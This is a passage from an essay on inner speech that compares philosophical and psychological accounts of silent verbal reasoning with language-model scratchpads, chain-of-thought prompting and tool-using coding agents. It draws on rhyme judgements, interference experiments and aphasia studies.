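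One argument that inner speech represents sound is that people use it to judge rhymes. The endings of "blood" and "mud" are spelled differently, but saying the words silently shows that they rhyme. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan adds that inner speech always seems to be in a particular language, such as English, and he thinks the speaker could recognize which language only by its sound.

Christopher Gauker, by contrast, thinks that inner speech has meaning but no sound. He takes it to consist of real words in the form of brain events. On his view, the voice that people seem to hear is a separate mental image of those words, and it is inaccurate because it presents silent events as sounds. People therefore literally think in words, but the voice in the head that most people would call inner speech is not inner speech.

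José Luis Bermúdez also thinks that inner speech represents only meaning, but he accepts that it has a sound. On his view, the sound is a property of the inner speech itself and not part of what it represents, just as a sentence can be printed in red ink without being about anything red. Bermúdez can therefore say that people judge rhymes by noticing how their inner speech sounds, as they could notice the colour of the ink.

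Peter Carruthers thinks inner speech normally represents both sound and meaning, as do Martínez-Manrique and Vicente in *The activity view of inner speech* (2015). This view fits most people's experience best, though not everyone's. The introduction to *Inner Speech: New Voices* (Langland-Hassan and Vicente, 2018) mentions research in which some people reported speaking inwardly without any particular words, and others reported inner speech without being aware of what it meant. If these reports are accurate, neither sound nor meaning is always present.

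### How one state could represent a sound and a meaning

Langland-Hassan has raised a problem for the view that a single mental state represents both a word's sound and its meaning. The sound of "dog" is connected to dogs only by convention. If mental states are distinguished by what they represent, then a state that represents a sound and a state that represents a fact about dogs should be two states. The sound and the meaning also have different uses. A person needs the sound to work out that "dog" rhymes with "log", and the meaning to work out that dogs feed their young on milk.

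Bermúdez avoids the problem by denying that inner speech represents its sound. Carruthers tries to solve it by comparing inner speech to vision. Different parts of the brain process the colour and shape of a tomato, but people see one red, round tomato, so the brain must collect the information in a single file. Carruthers thinks that the brain makes a similar file for each silent sentence. The file begins with the sound, and the system people use to understand others' speech then adds the meaning.

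But according to Langland-Hassan, such a file would receive information about the sentence, namely that it means that dogs are mammals. Somebody reasoning about dogs needs a thought about dogs. Carruthers can probably accept this, because he thinks that people interpret their own inner speech and that their actual judgements are unconscious. It is more of a problem for anyone who thinks the silent sentence is itself the judgement.

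Jesse Prinz suggests that one mental image can carry information about both the sound and the meaning of inner speech, and that people attend sometimes to the sound and sometimes to the meaning. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente object that Prinz also thinks all consciousness is sensory, so attending to the meaning would have to differ from attending to the sound through a further sensory image. That image would also have a sensory side and a meaning, and the same question would arise about it.

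On one view, inner speech is something people do. An act of speaking starts with the intention to express something, so nobody has to attach a meaning to the sounds afterwards. For example, the fragment "The ball!" might mean that we left the ball at home or that you lost it, and the speaker's intention determines which, not the sound.

This reply handles condensed speech better than the others do. It also incorporates much of Langland-Hassan's point, since it treats the sound and the meaning as distinct representations within one activity. Langland-Hassan accepts that the two probably occur together but prefers to use "inner speech" only for the sound. So the disagreement is partly about what to call inner speech, but the more substantial question is whether people have a definite meaning in mind before they find the words.

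### Thoughts without words

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who uses random beeps to sample people's experience, found that they sometimes report a definite thought with no words or images. For example, someone might be wondering whether a friend will drive his car or his truck, without saying this in their head or picturing either vehicle. Hurlburt and his colleagues call this unsymbolized thinking and estimate that it takes up about 22% of conscious life.

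Martínez-Manrique and Vicente propose that unsymbolized thinking is speech that the person abandons at the message stage. They start from research on movement. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also predicts what the movement will feel like, so that it can check the result. Carruthers and others think that the inner voice is a prediction of this kind, which the brain makes about the sound of speech that the person plans but never produces. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente suggest that the brain also predicts, at a higher level, what the sentence will mean. If the person stops before planning any sounds, only this prediction remains, and the person experiences it as a thought without words.

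This would explain why people can easily put an unsymbolized thought into words while insisting that there were no words at the time, and why the thought feels like something they were doing. But Martínez-Manrique and Vicente present the idea as speculation, and it depends on the brain being able to make non-sensory predictions conscious.

Reports of thinking without words may also be wrong. Carruthers suggests that people who give them may have used words or images without noticing, or may not have been thinking at all. A shopper might say that she was wondering which product to buy when she was only looking at the shelf. Hurlburt and his colleagues reply that people are more likely to make the opposite mistake, reporting words that weren't there because they assume that thinking is inner talk. More interviews are unlikely to settle this, since both sides can explain the same reports. Martínez-Manrique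 and Vicente claim only that theories of inner speech need to allow for unsymbolized thinking if it exists.

Kompa has a different worry about explaining the inner voice as a prediction. It is odd that the brain would predict the sound of a sentence the person never intended to say aloud, and there is no actual sound to compare with the prediction. The brain could compare the prediction with what the person meant to say, but only if the person already had something definite in mind.

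### Choosing a word and choosing a token

One step in Levelt's model looks much like a language model's choice of a token. His colleague Ardi Roelofs worked out how people select a lemma. When someone names a picture of a sheep, the concept of a sheep activates the lemma "sheep". It also slightly activates "goat", through related concepts such as animals and milk. At any moment, the chance of selecting a particular lemma is:

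*P*(lemma) = activation of that lemma ÷ total activation of all lemmas

A language model's softmax step has the same form, with *e* raised to the power of each token's score in place of the activation:

*P*(token) = *e*^(score of that token) ÷ sum of *e*^(score) over all tokens

The resemblance is fairly superficial, because any system that picks among competitors by their relative strength could use such a rule. Competition also affects people and models differently. Hearing the word "goat" slows people down when they are naming a sheep, whereas an ordinary language model does no extra computation when two tokens have similar probabilities.

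A person who says "goat" when naming a sheep has made a mistake, because the concept had already determined the right word. According to Levelt, people choose the wrong word less than once in a thousand times, and the wrong word is usually related in meaning to the right one. When a program draws a less probable token, the softmax rule doesn't make that token a mistake. It could be a mistake only if something earlier in the computation had determined what to say.

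A token is also more fully specified than a lemma, because it has a spelling and a place in a written sentence. The model needs no image of its sound. Langland-Hassan's problem therefore doesn't arise in its original form, since a token in a scratchpad is a word, or part of one, rather than a mental image of one. The philosopher Wade Munroe, however, holds that something is an instance of a word only if knowledge of that word, including its meaning and grammar, guided its production. Whether scratchpad tokens meet this condition depends on whether a model's grasp of how people use a word amounts to knowing what it means.

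In Levelt's terms, a model writing in a scratchpad always completes the last step of production, just as it does when it writes its answer. Nothing in the process corresponds to the signal that distinguished silent speech from attempted speech in Kunz and colleagues' recordings.

### Whether a model has a message

In Levelt's model of speech production, a speaker forms a message before choosing the words. The message determines what the words should express, and it lasts long enough for the speaker to check the words against it. The closest thing in a language model is the hidden state just before a sentence begins, which is not in English or any other language that people speak.

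Hidden states can also last. When a model computes a new token, its attention mechanism draws on results from its layers at earlier positions in the text. The model could recompute these results from the same text, but they can include information that the text doesn't state. The multiplication model that Bai and colleagues examined kept its partial products this way. So if random sampling picks an unlikely word, later steps can still use the computation that favoured a different one. In principle, the model could detect the mismatch and correct it, rather like the speaker who began to say "yellow".

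A language model's hidden state only has to produce scores for the next token, so it may contain nothing about how the sentence will end. However, later predictions depend on earlier hidden states through attention, so training adjusts the model partly to make those earlier states useful for later predictions. This gives some reason to expect hidden states to contain more than the next token requires. It makes planning possible but doesn't show that a model plans any particular sentence.

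Suppose a model is describing the boy and the dog, and the program draws "dog" as the first noun instead of "boy". If the model then writes that the dog is running away from the boy, it has kept the same content in different words, as a speaker with a message would. This is weak evidence of a prior message if the user's question already described the chase, since the content could come from there. A conclusion that appears nowhere in the text would be a better case. If the model reaches it through many different wordings, it may have had the conclusion from the start, or each wording may have led there step by step. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the hidden state before the first word and see whether the conclusion changes too.

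It is also uncertain whether people always have a message. Kompa points out that if the message were in English, the speaker would need an earlier message to produce it, and so on without end. Levelt avoids this by proposing that the message is in an innate mental language, but this leaves unexplained how people produce sentences in that language. Kompa thinks images, feelings or an earlier silent sentence can set off inner speech, and that the thought may become definite only as the person finds the words. Bermúdez similarly allows that putting a thought into words can help form it, although he thinks the finished sentence expresses a thought that exists by then.

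Munroe argues in *Talking to Ourselves* that people can't think about some subjects, such as the number 523, without words for them or some similar code, so there could be no wordless thought of 523 for the words to express. He complains that current models of inner speech still treat language mainly as a way of turning wordless concepts into sound.

So the hidden state before each token doesn't by itself show that a scratchpad expresses a prior thought. Before a model writes "therefore", its hidden state might already contain the conclusion, or it might only make "therefore" likely and leave the conclusion open. If Kompa is right, a person can also silently say "therefore" before reaching a conclusion and still be thinking.

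## How words said to oneself move reasoning forward

If people sometimes say "therefore" to themselves before they have reached a conclusion, the words may be helping them reach it. Kompa lists eleven ways inner speech might be useful, from planning to self-control, and says the list is far from complete. For reasoning, the main suggestions are that silent words store results, prompt the next step, combine information from different parts of the mind, and turn thoughts into things people can examine. A model's scratchpad does some of these jobs better than others.

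### Holding a number in mind

To multiply 47 by 6 in her head, a person might start with seven sixes, which are 42. The 2 is the last digit of the answer. The 4 stands for four tens, and she holds "four" in mind while she works out that four sixes are 24. She then adds the four to make 28, puts the 2 on the end and gets 282.

The psychologist Alan Baddeley's theory of working memory explains how she keeps "four" in mind. Working memory keeps a small amount of information available while a person uses it. The sound of a word fades within seconds, but she can refresh it by silently repeating the word as often as she needs to. Baddeley called this process the phonological loop. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, scholars began to see inner speech as this loop at work after Baddeley and Hitch published their model in 1974.

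Munroe argues that inner speech is part of reasoning and not just an aid to it, even though the loop only gives back what went into it. On Baddeley's model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the loop keeps the sound of "four" and not the number. To add, the person has to interpret the sound as a word for the number four. Munroe concludes that the inner speech and its interpretation are essential to the calculation, and to much other reasoning in which people reach an intermediate conclusion and use it later.

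The sum shows how much this interpretation involves, because it contains two fours that sound alike. She has to multiply the 4 in 47 by six and then add the carried 4. If she adds it first, she will multiply eight by six instead of four by six and get 482. She needs to know both which number she has said and what it is for, and she can't learn either from the sound alone.

Munroe's argument depends on Baddeley's claim that working memory stores only sensory information. But Baddeley later added another store, the episodic buffer, which combines information from several sources. If this buffer can hold the number itself, the person may not need to recover it from a sound.

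Some people calculate without words. *What's So Special About Reasoning?* (Munroe, 2023) describes people who add by picturing a Japanese abacus and moving its beads. Each column has one upper bead worth five and four lower beads worth one each, and these values are ten times larger with each column to the left. Moving the imaginary beads is how these people calculate, so the beads do more than store the result. Munroe claims there that exact mental calculation needs some learned system of number symbols, which could be words, numerals or beads. In a summary of another paper, Munroe calls inner speech the only medium for thinking about whole numbers. That is hard to reconcile with the abacus users unless "inner speech" includes imaginary beads.

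In *Semiotics in the head*, Munroe (2023) raises a further difficulty. If the person means to carry four but silently says "five", she seems to have made a slip. But if her thought consisted of the word, she thought "five" and had no separate thought of four for the word to depart from. Munroe offers an account of slips to deal with this.

Words can also be a poor way to store information. *Inner Speech: Nature and Functions* (Vicente and Martínez-Manrique, 2011) describes experiments in which people watched a video of a man and later had to identify him. Those who first described him in words were worse at picking him out than those who read an unrelated text instead.

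A scratchpad stores words more reliably than the phonological loop does. If a model writes "carry 4", the 4 stays in the text without rehearsal. The model still has to interpret the 4, because the token is the same whether the next step is to add it or multiply by it. Its layers do this by combining the token with the text around it, so a 4 to be added has a different hidden state from a 4 to be multiplied. This is a reasonable counterpart to the interpretation that Munroe describes, although the model starts from a written symbol rather than a sound.

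Writing results down also helps a model because of the order of its layers. When a layer draws on earlier positions in the text, it can use only what the layer below it computed there, so no layer at the next position can use a result that first appears in the last layer. If the model writes the result as a token, the token enters at the first layer, and every layer can work from it. As in Munroe's account, the result has to become a symbol and be read before the next step can happen.

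A language model can use some intermediate results without writing them down. If it computes a partial product in an early layer, higher layers at later positions can use that product directly, as they did in the multiplication model that Bai and colleagues examined.

Writing can also help a model without storing a result. Buckner describes an experiment by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman with two sets of artificial problems that their models could not solve directly. After they trained the models to write rows of meaningless dots before answering, accuracy rose to between 94% and 100%. Each dot gave the model another position at which to compute. So when a model does better after writing "carry 4", it may be using the number, the extra computation or both.

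### Asking and answering

Many everyday problems, unlike multiplication, have no set procedure for solving them. Keith Frankish gives the example of a woman deciding whether to go to a party where she might meet Henry, a colleague who annoys her.

Frankish thinks inner speech breaks a big problem into smaller ones that automatic processes can solve. For a woman invited to a party, "Should I go?" may be too broad for any of these processes. "What will it be like?" is narrower, and it leads her to remember earlier parties and make a prediction about Henry. Putting the prediction into words prompts a feeling about spending an evening with him. Each sentence expresses the result of one process and gives the next something to work on, until she has an answer she accepts. *Thinking through talking to yourself* (Munroe, 2023) suggests that a silent sentence works as a judgement, and ends an inquiry,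 when the person is confident enough in it. Frankish also thinks that telling oneself "I won't go" can be a way of committing oneself, which is separate from finding the answer.

This account explains how people can solve problems that none of their automatic processes could solve alone, but it explains less about how they choose the questions. If the woman had asked who else was coming, she might have thought of a friend and gone. If she needs to reason about which question to ask, that reasoning will need questions of its own, and so on. Frankish can avoid this regress by saying that the questions also come to mind automatically. People could learn useful ones from others, much as Vygotsky thought children learn to guide themselves with questions that adults once asked them. But then how well the loop works depends on which questions the person is in the habit of asking.

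It is also unclear whether the loop needs words. A mental picture of Henry telling a long story might have put her off just as quickly. Researchers can test this by interfering with people's inner speech while they solve problems.

Scratchpads work much like Frankish's loop. The model writes each line and then reads it as part of its input. Buckner reports that a version of GPT-3 improved from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of arithmetic problems when researchers added phrases such as "Let's think step by step". Such phrases contain no information about the problems, so the improvement must have come from what the model wrote next. Buckner, who has taught introductory logic for twenty years, says that similar reminders can make a dramatic difference to students.

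Prystawski, Li and Goodman have an explanation for why small steps help, which Buckner summarises. A model's training text tends to mention closely related things together. The model may therefore learn how *a* bears on *b* and how *b* bears on *c* without having seen any text that connects *a* with *c*. In the simplest case, where *a* affects *c* only through *b*, the correct probability is:

*P*(*c* | *a*) = Σ *P*(*c* | *b*) *P*(*b* | *a*), summing over every possible *b*

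Suppose a party is for the sales team. A model that has never linked sales parties with unpleasant evenings can write that Henry will be there, and from that conclude that the evening will be unpleasant.

The formula accounts for every possible *b*, but a model using a scratchpad usually follows only one at a time. If it happens to write that Henry is on holiday, it may plan a delightful evening without considering the other possibilities. Buckner describes Tree of Thoughts, a system that reduces this problem by having the model write and rate several possible next steps. A separate program then uses the ratings to decide which to pursue.

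Researchers tested Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, one answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 solved 7.3% of these problems unaided and 74% with Tree of Thoughts, which kept up to five options at each stage. The search program supplied some of the control that Frankish's account leaves to habit.

The woman's questions also bring back things other than words, such as particular evenings and how she felt about them. When a model without access to other records writes "What was the last party like?", the same network that wrote the question has to answer it. The network has no memory of a party unless the text describes one, but it can easily produce a plausible sentence about one, then reason from that invented fact as smoothly as from a true one.

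### Combining information from different systems

Carruthers proposed a more ambitious role for inner speech in his earlier work. He thinks the mind contains many specialised systems, or modules, which don't share information well. On this proposal, the language system can combine the results of several modules in one sentence.

Suppose a person is looking for a ball in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall. One mental module registers the shape of the room, but by shape alone, two opposite corners look the same. Another registers the colour of the walls but not the layout. The language system combines the two in the sentence "It's to the left of the blue wall." When the person says this silently, the system that understands speech interprets it and passes the meaning to other modules, a process researchers call global broadcast. Those modules can then use it to plan a route or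 remember the place.

Some evidence fits the proposal. Buckner cites Linda Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues, who found that children who could produce phrases such as "to the left of the blue wall" were better at combining information about objects and space to find their bearings. But these children may simply have been more advanced in general. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues also found that adults were worse at combining the two kinds of information while repeating distracting sentences.

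It is unclear where the two pieces of information are combined, because the language system must already have both to produce the sentence. That would mean they are combined before the person says anything, and the silent sentence only spreads the result. Carruthers could reply that they are combined only in the language system. Language would then be essential for combining them, but the inner voice would matter only for broadcasting the result.

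Kompa doubts that the sound of a sentence would be a good way to broadcast information. She thinks a more abstract form would probably work better, especially if the modules are as separate as Carruthers believes. A book review in Inference objects to Carruthers's view that sentences of inner speech become meaningful only when the thinker hears and understands them. According to the review, linguists hold that the language system fixes a sentence's meaning before anyone utters it. If so, the mind would not need to turn the meaning into sound and back again before broadcasting it.

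Buckner thinks artificial systems might help clarify this, because neural networks are good at converting one format into another, such as text into images. If separate networks could make good use of each other's sentences, the problem of decoding a broadcast would look less serious. He adds that the experiment could instead show that the networks don't understand the sentences well enough.

An ordinary language model has much less need for words to combine information. Parts of it specialise, but it has no obvious counterpart to a shape module that is cut off from a colour module. Attention can combine distant remarks about the room's shape and its blue wall, and later layers can use the result before the model writes a word. A written token is still a kind of broadcast, because it reaches every layer at all later positions, but it spreads information within one network rather than between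 separate ones.

### Examining a thought

Inner speech may also let people check their thoughts. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that putting thoughts into words turns them into objects that people can inspect. For example, an experiment by Evans and Brooks used this argument: if a shape isn't a triangle, then it isn't red; this shape isn't red; so it isn't a triangle. The argument sounds reasonable, but someone who goes over it again may notice that a blue triangle fits both premises and not the conclusion. Clark calls such thinking about one's own thinking "second-order dynamics".

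José Luis Bermúdez makes the stronger claim that people can't consciously think about thoughts without language. Bernués and Jorba (2025) set out his argument in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*. To judge whether one thought supports another, a person has to hold both in mind consciously, in a form that shows their structure. People are conscious of mental images, but these lack the right structure. An innate mental language, if there is one, has that structure, but people aren't conscious of it. Sentences of a natural language meet both conditions. People usually say them silently, although Bermúdez allows that speaking them aloud, writing them or picturing them in print would also work.

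Bermúdez (2026), in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, gives the example of thinking that somebody believes the church is to the left of the Chinese restaurant. A picture of the street would show where the buildings are, but it wouldn't separate the church, the restaurant and the relation between them. The believer must be able to combine these parts in other thoughts, such as that the restaurant is to the left of the bank.

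Bernués and Jorba think the evidence is against him. They cite a study by Langenhoff and colleagues in which children aged four to six decided which toys were "blickets", an invented category, and said how sure they were. When a person introduced as an expert disagreed, the children became less confident and looked for more information. In another study, Gardier and Geurten gave memory tests to children as young as two and a half, who pointed to a picture of a confident or a doubtful character to show how sure they were. The children could also ask for a clue if they thought they had made a mistake. Psychologists generally think inner speech develops at about six or seven, so the children in these studies probably weren't using it. Bernués and Jorba also cite the experiment by Evans and Brooks, in which people judged arguments just as well while counting aloud.

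The studies of children are weaker evidence than they seem. The children already spoke a language, and Bermúdez's claim is about language in general, not just inner speech. In the blicket study, the researchers asked the children how sure they were that certain toys were blickets. The question gave the children a sentence expressing the thought, so they didn't have to produce one. A child who points to a doubtful face may also be expressing a feeling of doubt without thinking about a thought.

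Bernués and Jorba add an everyday example. A man sees a light on in the flat he shares with his partner, a teacher who should be at work. He remembers a newspaper front page about a city holiday, then remembers that schools finish early on holidays, and concludes that she is home. He need not have said any of this to himself. But he doesn't ask whether his evidence supports his conclusion, so Bermúdez could accept that he reasons without words. On Bermúdez's view, people need language only to examine their reasoning.

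Their other objection starts from condensed inner speech, such as a silent "The meeting!", which doesn't show the structure of a thought. If unconscious processes work out the full thought, the person examines the result of those processes, and the inner speech seems superfluous. If the person spells out the thought consciously, a formula of logic would show its structure most clearly, but such a formula is nothing like ordinary inner speech.

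Bermúdez replies that unconscious processes settle what the words mean before the person experiences them. A silent sentence comes with its meaning, much as other people's speech does, so the person doesn't have to examine a second, clearer version. Inner speech serves to make the thought available for inspection, not to remove ambiguity. He also denies that people need formulas, since medieval logicians explained in Latin the difference between every farmer beating the same donkey and every farmer beating some donkey or other, and anyone who writes a thought as a formula has to begin with a sentence.

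This answers the worry about formulas, but fragments remain a problem. If "The meeting!" can have a complete meaning that its words don't express, it is hard to see why an image couldn't as well. Martínez-Manrique and Vicente made a similar point in 2010. Bermúdez could appeal to his suspicion that such fragments play little part when people check their reasoning. His claim would then apply only to fairly explicit inner speech, though that may be enough for his argument.

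His response to the experiments makes the claim harder to test. He thinks animals and infants have simpler abilities that resemble logical reasoning and thinking about thoughts, and he suspects the studies may have found only these. He may be right, but he needs to say in advance what a person without language would have to do to prove him wrong. Clark's weaker claim, that words make thoughts easier to check, doesn't have this problem.

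A scratchpad suits the part of this work that needs an object. The written sentences, including words such as "if" and "not", remain available for the model to reread. The model could write the argument about triangles, then write that a blue triangle is a counterexample. This would still not meet Bermúdez's definition unless the model were conscious of the argument.

A model might also write "Wait, that doesn't follow" because such remarks often appear in good solutions, regardless of the argument. A researcher could test this by changing the second premise to "this shape is red" and the conclusion to "so it is a triangle". The argument would then be valid, so a model that was checking it should stop objecting.

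### The language model as part of a larger agent

In all four accounts, the words work alongside something else, such as a memory of parties or a module for shapes. Buckner proposes using a language model in the same way, as the inner speech of an agent whose other parts supply what the model lacks. He calls language models "agent smoothies" because they blend the writing of millions of people with different points of view. By themselves, they lack lasting memories, stable goals, a single perspective on the world and emotional reactions. A chatbot can answer an insult angrily, but if the user deletes the insult, the chatbot keeps no record of the quarrel.

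Buckner builds partly on an idea from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who suggested in 1988 that a neural network could have two levels, one that recognises patterns quickly and in parallel and another that follows rules in language, slowly and one step at a time. Buckner thinks a language model could serve as the second level. Because it produces one token at a time, it would be a bottleneck, and the other parts of the agent could coordinate through its sentences.

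One of his examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system that Google researchers described in 2022. A person told it to put coloured blocks into bowls of different colours. One component described the scene in words. The language model then wrote a goal, such as putting the yellow block in the blue bowl, followed by an instruction for the next movement. After each movement, another component reported whether it had succeeded. All these sentences went into a shared text that the language model read before writing the next instruction. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and told the system why it had failed, the model suggested finding a lighter one.

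This is closer to Carruthers's proposal than an ordinary scratchpad is, because the sentences carry information between separate systems. They also store the goal and prompt the next step. The heavy block example includes a little of the reflection that Clark describes, although a person explained the failure.

Other systems on Buckner's list set some of their own goals. One, developed by Cédric Colas and colleagues, explored a kitchen described in text. It started with simple goals, such as picking up a yellow potato, and combined them into new ones, such as using all three types of potato in one dish. Buckner sees this as a step towards agency, because a programmer normally has to specify a learning system's goals.

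His examples stop at 2024. In 2026, people use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which consist of a language model and a program that carries out the commands the model writes. The model might run a test, read the error message, change a file and run the test again. It can also save notes for a later session.

These agents partly support Buckner's view. The error message comes from outside the model, so it can correct a mistake in the scratchpad that another line from the same model might only repeat. The files also preserve work that would not fit in the text the model reads at once.

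But the language model does much more in these agents than Buckner's comparison suggests. The Google robot had separate components to describe the scene and judge success. In a coding agent, one model usually makes the plan, chooses the command, interprets the result (often including pictures) and decides when the work is finished. Most of the rest is ordinary software. Swapping only the model for a much weaker one would make the agent far less capable, which suggests that the model is more than the agent's inner voice.

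The text that passes through the model is a better match for inner speech. The model writes and interprets this text, so the model corresponds to the woman's language system and to many of the automatic processes that her silent questions trigger. Buckner's proposal makes most sense for systems like the Google robot, where other components do much of the thinking.

Buckner's example of the deleted insult also applies to coding agents, up to a point. If somebody deletes the user's request, the notes and the unfinished work, the agent has no trace left of what it was trying to do. The woman, by contrast, would still dread an evening with Henry even if she forgot every word she had said to herself about it. A model's weights contain lasting tendencies from training, such as a habit of trying again when a test fails, but every agent that runs on the same model has them, whatever its project.

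## How much human reasoning depends on inner speech

Researchers can delete a model's scratchpad and see whether its answers get worse. Psychologists can't remove a person's inner speech, so they occupy it with irrelevant words, study people who have lost language after a stroke, scan people's brains while they reason, and compare people who report a lot of inner speech with people who report little.

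These methods answer different questions. Someone may use inner speech for a task without needing it. An adult may be able to reason without words, but only because language helped her learn to do so as a child.

### Keeping the inner voice busy

In a typical experiment, people do a task while repeating the days of the week aloud, a technique called articulatory suppression. The repetition makes it hard to say anything else silently, so if people do worse at the task, they may have been relying on inner speech. But they may just have been distracted. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough therefore recommend adding a condition in which people tap out a pattern. If repeating words hurts their performance more than tapping does, they probably relied partly on words to do the task.

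In one test of task switching, people work down a list of numbers, adding to one and subtracting from the next. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) reports that articulatory suppression makes people worse at this when they have to remember which operation comes next, but not when a symbol or colour shows it. People seem to use silent words to remind themselves of the operation when nothing on the page shows it.

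Inner speech seems to help with planning too. Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough (2010) gave children aged seven to ten the Tower of London puzzle, which requires working out a sequence of moves to rearrange coloured pieces on pegs. The children did worse while repeating a word than while tapping a foot.

Inner speech seems to matter less for logical arguments. Counting aloud didn't impair reasoning in the experiment by Evans and Brooks. Toms, Morris and Ward (1993) found that irrelevant speech didn't impair reasoning with "if" statements either, although remembering digits did impair it on harder arguments. They concluded that this kind of reasoning uses working memory but doesn't store its steps as sounds or pictures. However, the arguments in these experiments are short, and people can usually look at the premises while they think.

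In *Verbal interference paradigms*, Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2023) reviewed 101 studies of this kind. They concluded that silent language probably helps people remember and categorise things with obvious names, remind themselves what to do, and do mental arithmetic. They found less evidence that it helps with reasoning about detailed visual patterns, combining information from different senses, or working out what other people believe.

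Experiments conflict on whether adults need inner speech to reason about other people's beliefs. Newton and de Villiers (2007) showed adults silent films about someone with a false belief, such as a person who doesn't know that an object has moved. Adults who were repeating speech at the time could not predict what the person would do, but adults who were tapping a rhythm could. Forgeot d'Arc and Ramus (2011) ran a similar experiment and found that adults could still make the prediction while repeating speech.

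One reason for such disagreements is that repeating words may distract people as well as block their inner speech. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* makes this objection and compares the effect to that of using a phone while driving, which can impair people as much as being drunk, even if the phone is hands-free. The phone presumably impairs drivers by distracting them rather than by blocking inner speech. Tapping is a fair control only if it is as distracting as the verbal task, and experimenters often don't check whether it is.

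Inner speech might also survive the interference. Saying "Monday" over and over occupies the part of speech production that plans mouth movements. If Grandchamp and colleagues are right that inner speech can stop well before that stage, a condensed version might continue. Some experimenters instead use shadowing, in which people repeat a recorded passage as they hear it. This leaves less room for other words but takes more attention. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (2026) notes that researchers use many different tasks of this kind and that choosing between them isn't straightforward.

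### The room with the blue wall

Carruthers's example of the rectangular room with one blue wall comes from the most famous interference experiment. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) had adults watch someone hide an object in a corner of such a room. The adults then turned around with their eyes closed until they lost their bearings, and looked for the object.

Adults normally went to the correct corner. When shadowing speech, they went to the diagonally opposite corner about as often as the correct one, as they would if they had noticed the shape of the room but ignored the blue wall. Young children and rats had made the same mistake in earlier experiments. Adults who had to clap back a rhythm did much better, so distraction alone didn't seem to explain the result.

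Later experiments weakened what had looked like strong evidence that adults need language to combine the two facts. Ratliff and Newcombe (2008) got the same result only when they hadn't told people in advance what the task would be. When they gave explicit instructions, people used the blue wall even while shadowing. A spatial task interfered at least as much as the verbal one, and in a larger room neither interfered. So shadowing may make people less likely to notice the wall or think of using it, but they can still combine its colour with the shape of the room.

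Evidence also comes from people and animals without much language. Bek, Blades, Siegal and Varley (2010) found that people with severe language loss could still use a landmark to find their bearings. Sovrano, Bisazza and Vallortigara (2002) trained fish in a rectangular tank with one blue wall, and the fish learned to pick the correct corner. Carruthers could reasonably reply that fish need many trials to learn what an adult does at once, but that would make language a quick way of combining information rather than the only way.

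### Reasoning after losing language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, usually a stroke. Some people with aphasia mainly have trouble producing speech and others understanding it, though most have some difficulty with both. If someone with severe aphasia can still do a kind of reasoning, that reasoning doesn't require the language they have lost.

Varley and Siegal (2000) described a man who could hardly understand or produce sentences but did well on tests of reasoning about causes and about other people's false beliefs. Varley, Klessinger, Romanowski and Siegal (2005) tested three people with severe aphasia on arithmetic. The patients couldn't reliably tell a sentence like "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", but they knew that 5 − 10 is not the same as 10 − 5. They could also use brackets correctly in problems such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2).

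Sentences and sums are useful to compare because both depend on the order and grouping of symbols. These people could no longer use order in sentences but could still use it in arithmetic, so the two abilities must be at least partly separate. They worked with written numerals, so the results don't show that they calculated without symbols. Because only a few people took part, the results show that arithmetic can survive language loss, but not how often it does.

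Larger studies are less encouraging. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports that people who were worse at understanding and repeating speech also did worse at arranging pictures in a sensible order. Poor comprehension was also strongly related to poor performance on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and work it out again when the rule changes.

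Strokes often damage several neighbouring brain areas, so one injury can impair both language and reasoning even if neither depends on the other. This makes the correlations hard to interpret, and they can't outweigh the cases in which reasoning survived. They still suggest that losing language often makes problem-solving harder. Baldo and colleagues (2005) found that people without brain damage also did worse on the card test during articulatory suppression, and a stroke can't explain that result.

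One of the aphasia results suggests that the inner voice doesn't fully explain performance on the picture task. Some people with aphasia can repeat speech fairly well but have trouble understanding it. They did very badly on the task, even though they could presumably still rehearse words. If language helped with this task, it did more than keep sounds in memory.

### Losing speech and losing inner speech

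People with aphasia may still have inner speech. In the pilot study *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, most participants said they used it often. One of the two exceptions said he saw words in his head as if on a teleprompter, without always hearing or saying them. But he was unaware of his language problems, so his description may not be reliable.

Asking people to judge rhymes is a more objective test of inner speech. In *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*, Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues (2015) tested 11 people with aphasia and 12 without it. On each trial, participants saw two pictures and had to decide silently whether the names rhymed. Half of the rhyming pairs had endings that were spelled differently, such as "box" and "socks", so that picturing the written words wouldn't help much.

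The people without aphasia got an average of 36.4 out of 40 right, while the people with aphasia got 21.6, which is about what they would have got by guessing. The difference is almost four standard deviations. Yet when an experimenter said pairs of words aloud, the people with aphasia correctly judged whether the words rhymed for an average of 8.7 out of 10 pairs, so most of them still knew what a rhyme was. Some could also name pictures aloud with little difficulty.

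Their scores on silent rhyming did not correlate significantly with their scores on attention or executive function, which covers abilities such as planning and switching between tasks. One woman scored only 17 out of 40 on silent rhyming but 37 out of 40 on executive function, where 24 counts as normal. Her case suggests that a person can plan and solve problems normally while being unable to do something that most people do with inner speech. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence because, with only 11 people, a correlation would have had to be about 0.6 or more to be significant.

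It is also unclear exactly what she had lost. To judge a rhyme silently, a person has to find both names, keep both sounds in mind and compare them. Langland-Hassan and colleagues point out that a person could say the words silently and still fail to compare them. So a low score shows that something in this process has gone wrong, but it doesn't show that the person has lost inner speech.

### What aphasia can't test

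Most people who get aphasia have been speaking for decades. They learned arithmetic from teachers who explained it, and they heard many conversations about what other people want and believe. If language helped them learn to do arithmetic and understand other people, those abilities might still survive the loss of language. Varley's cases show that adults can reason without much language, but not that they could have learned to reason without it.

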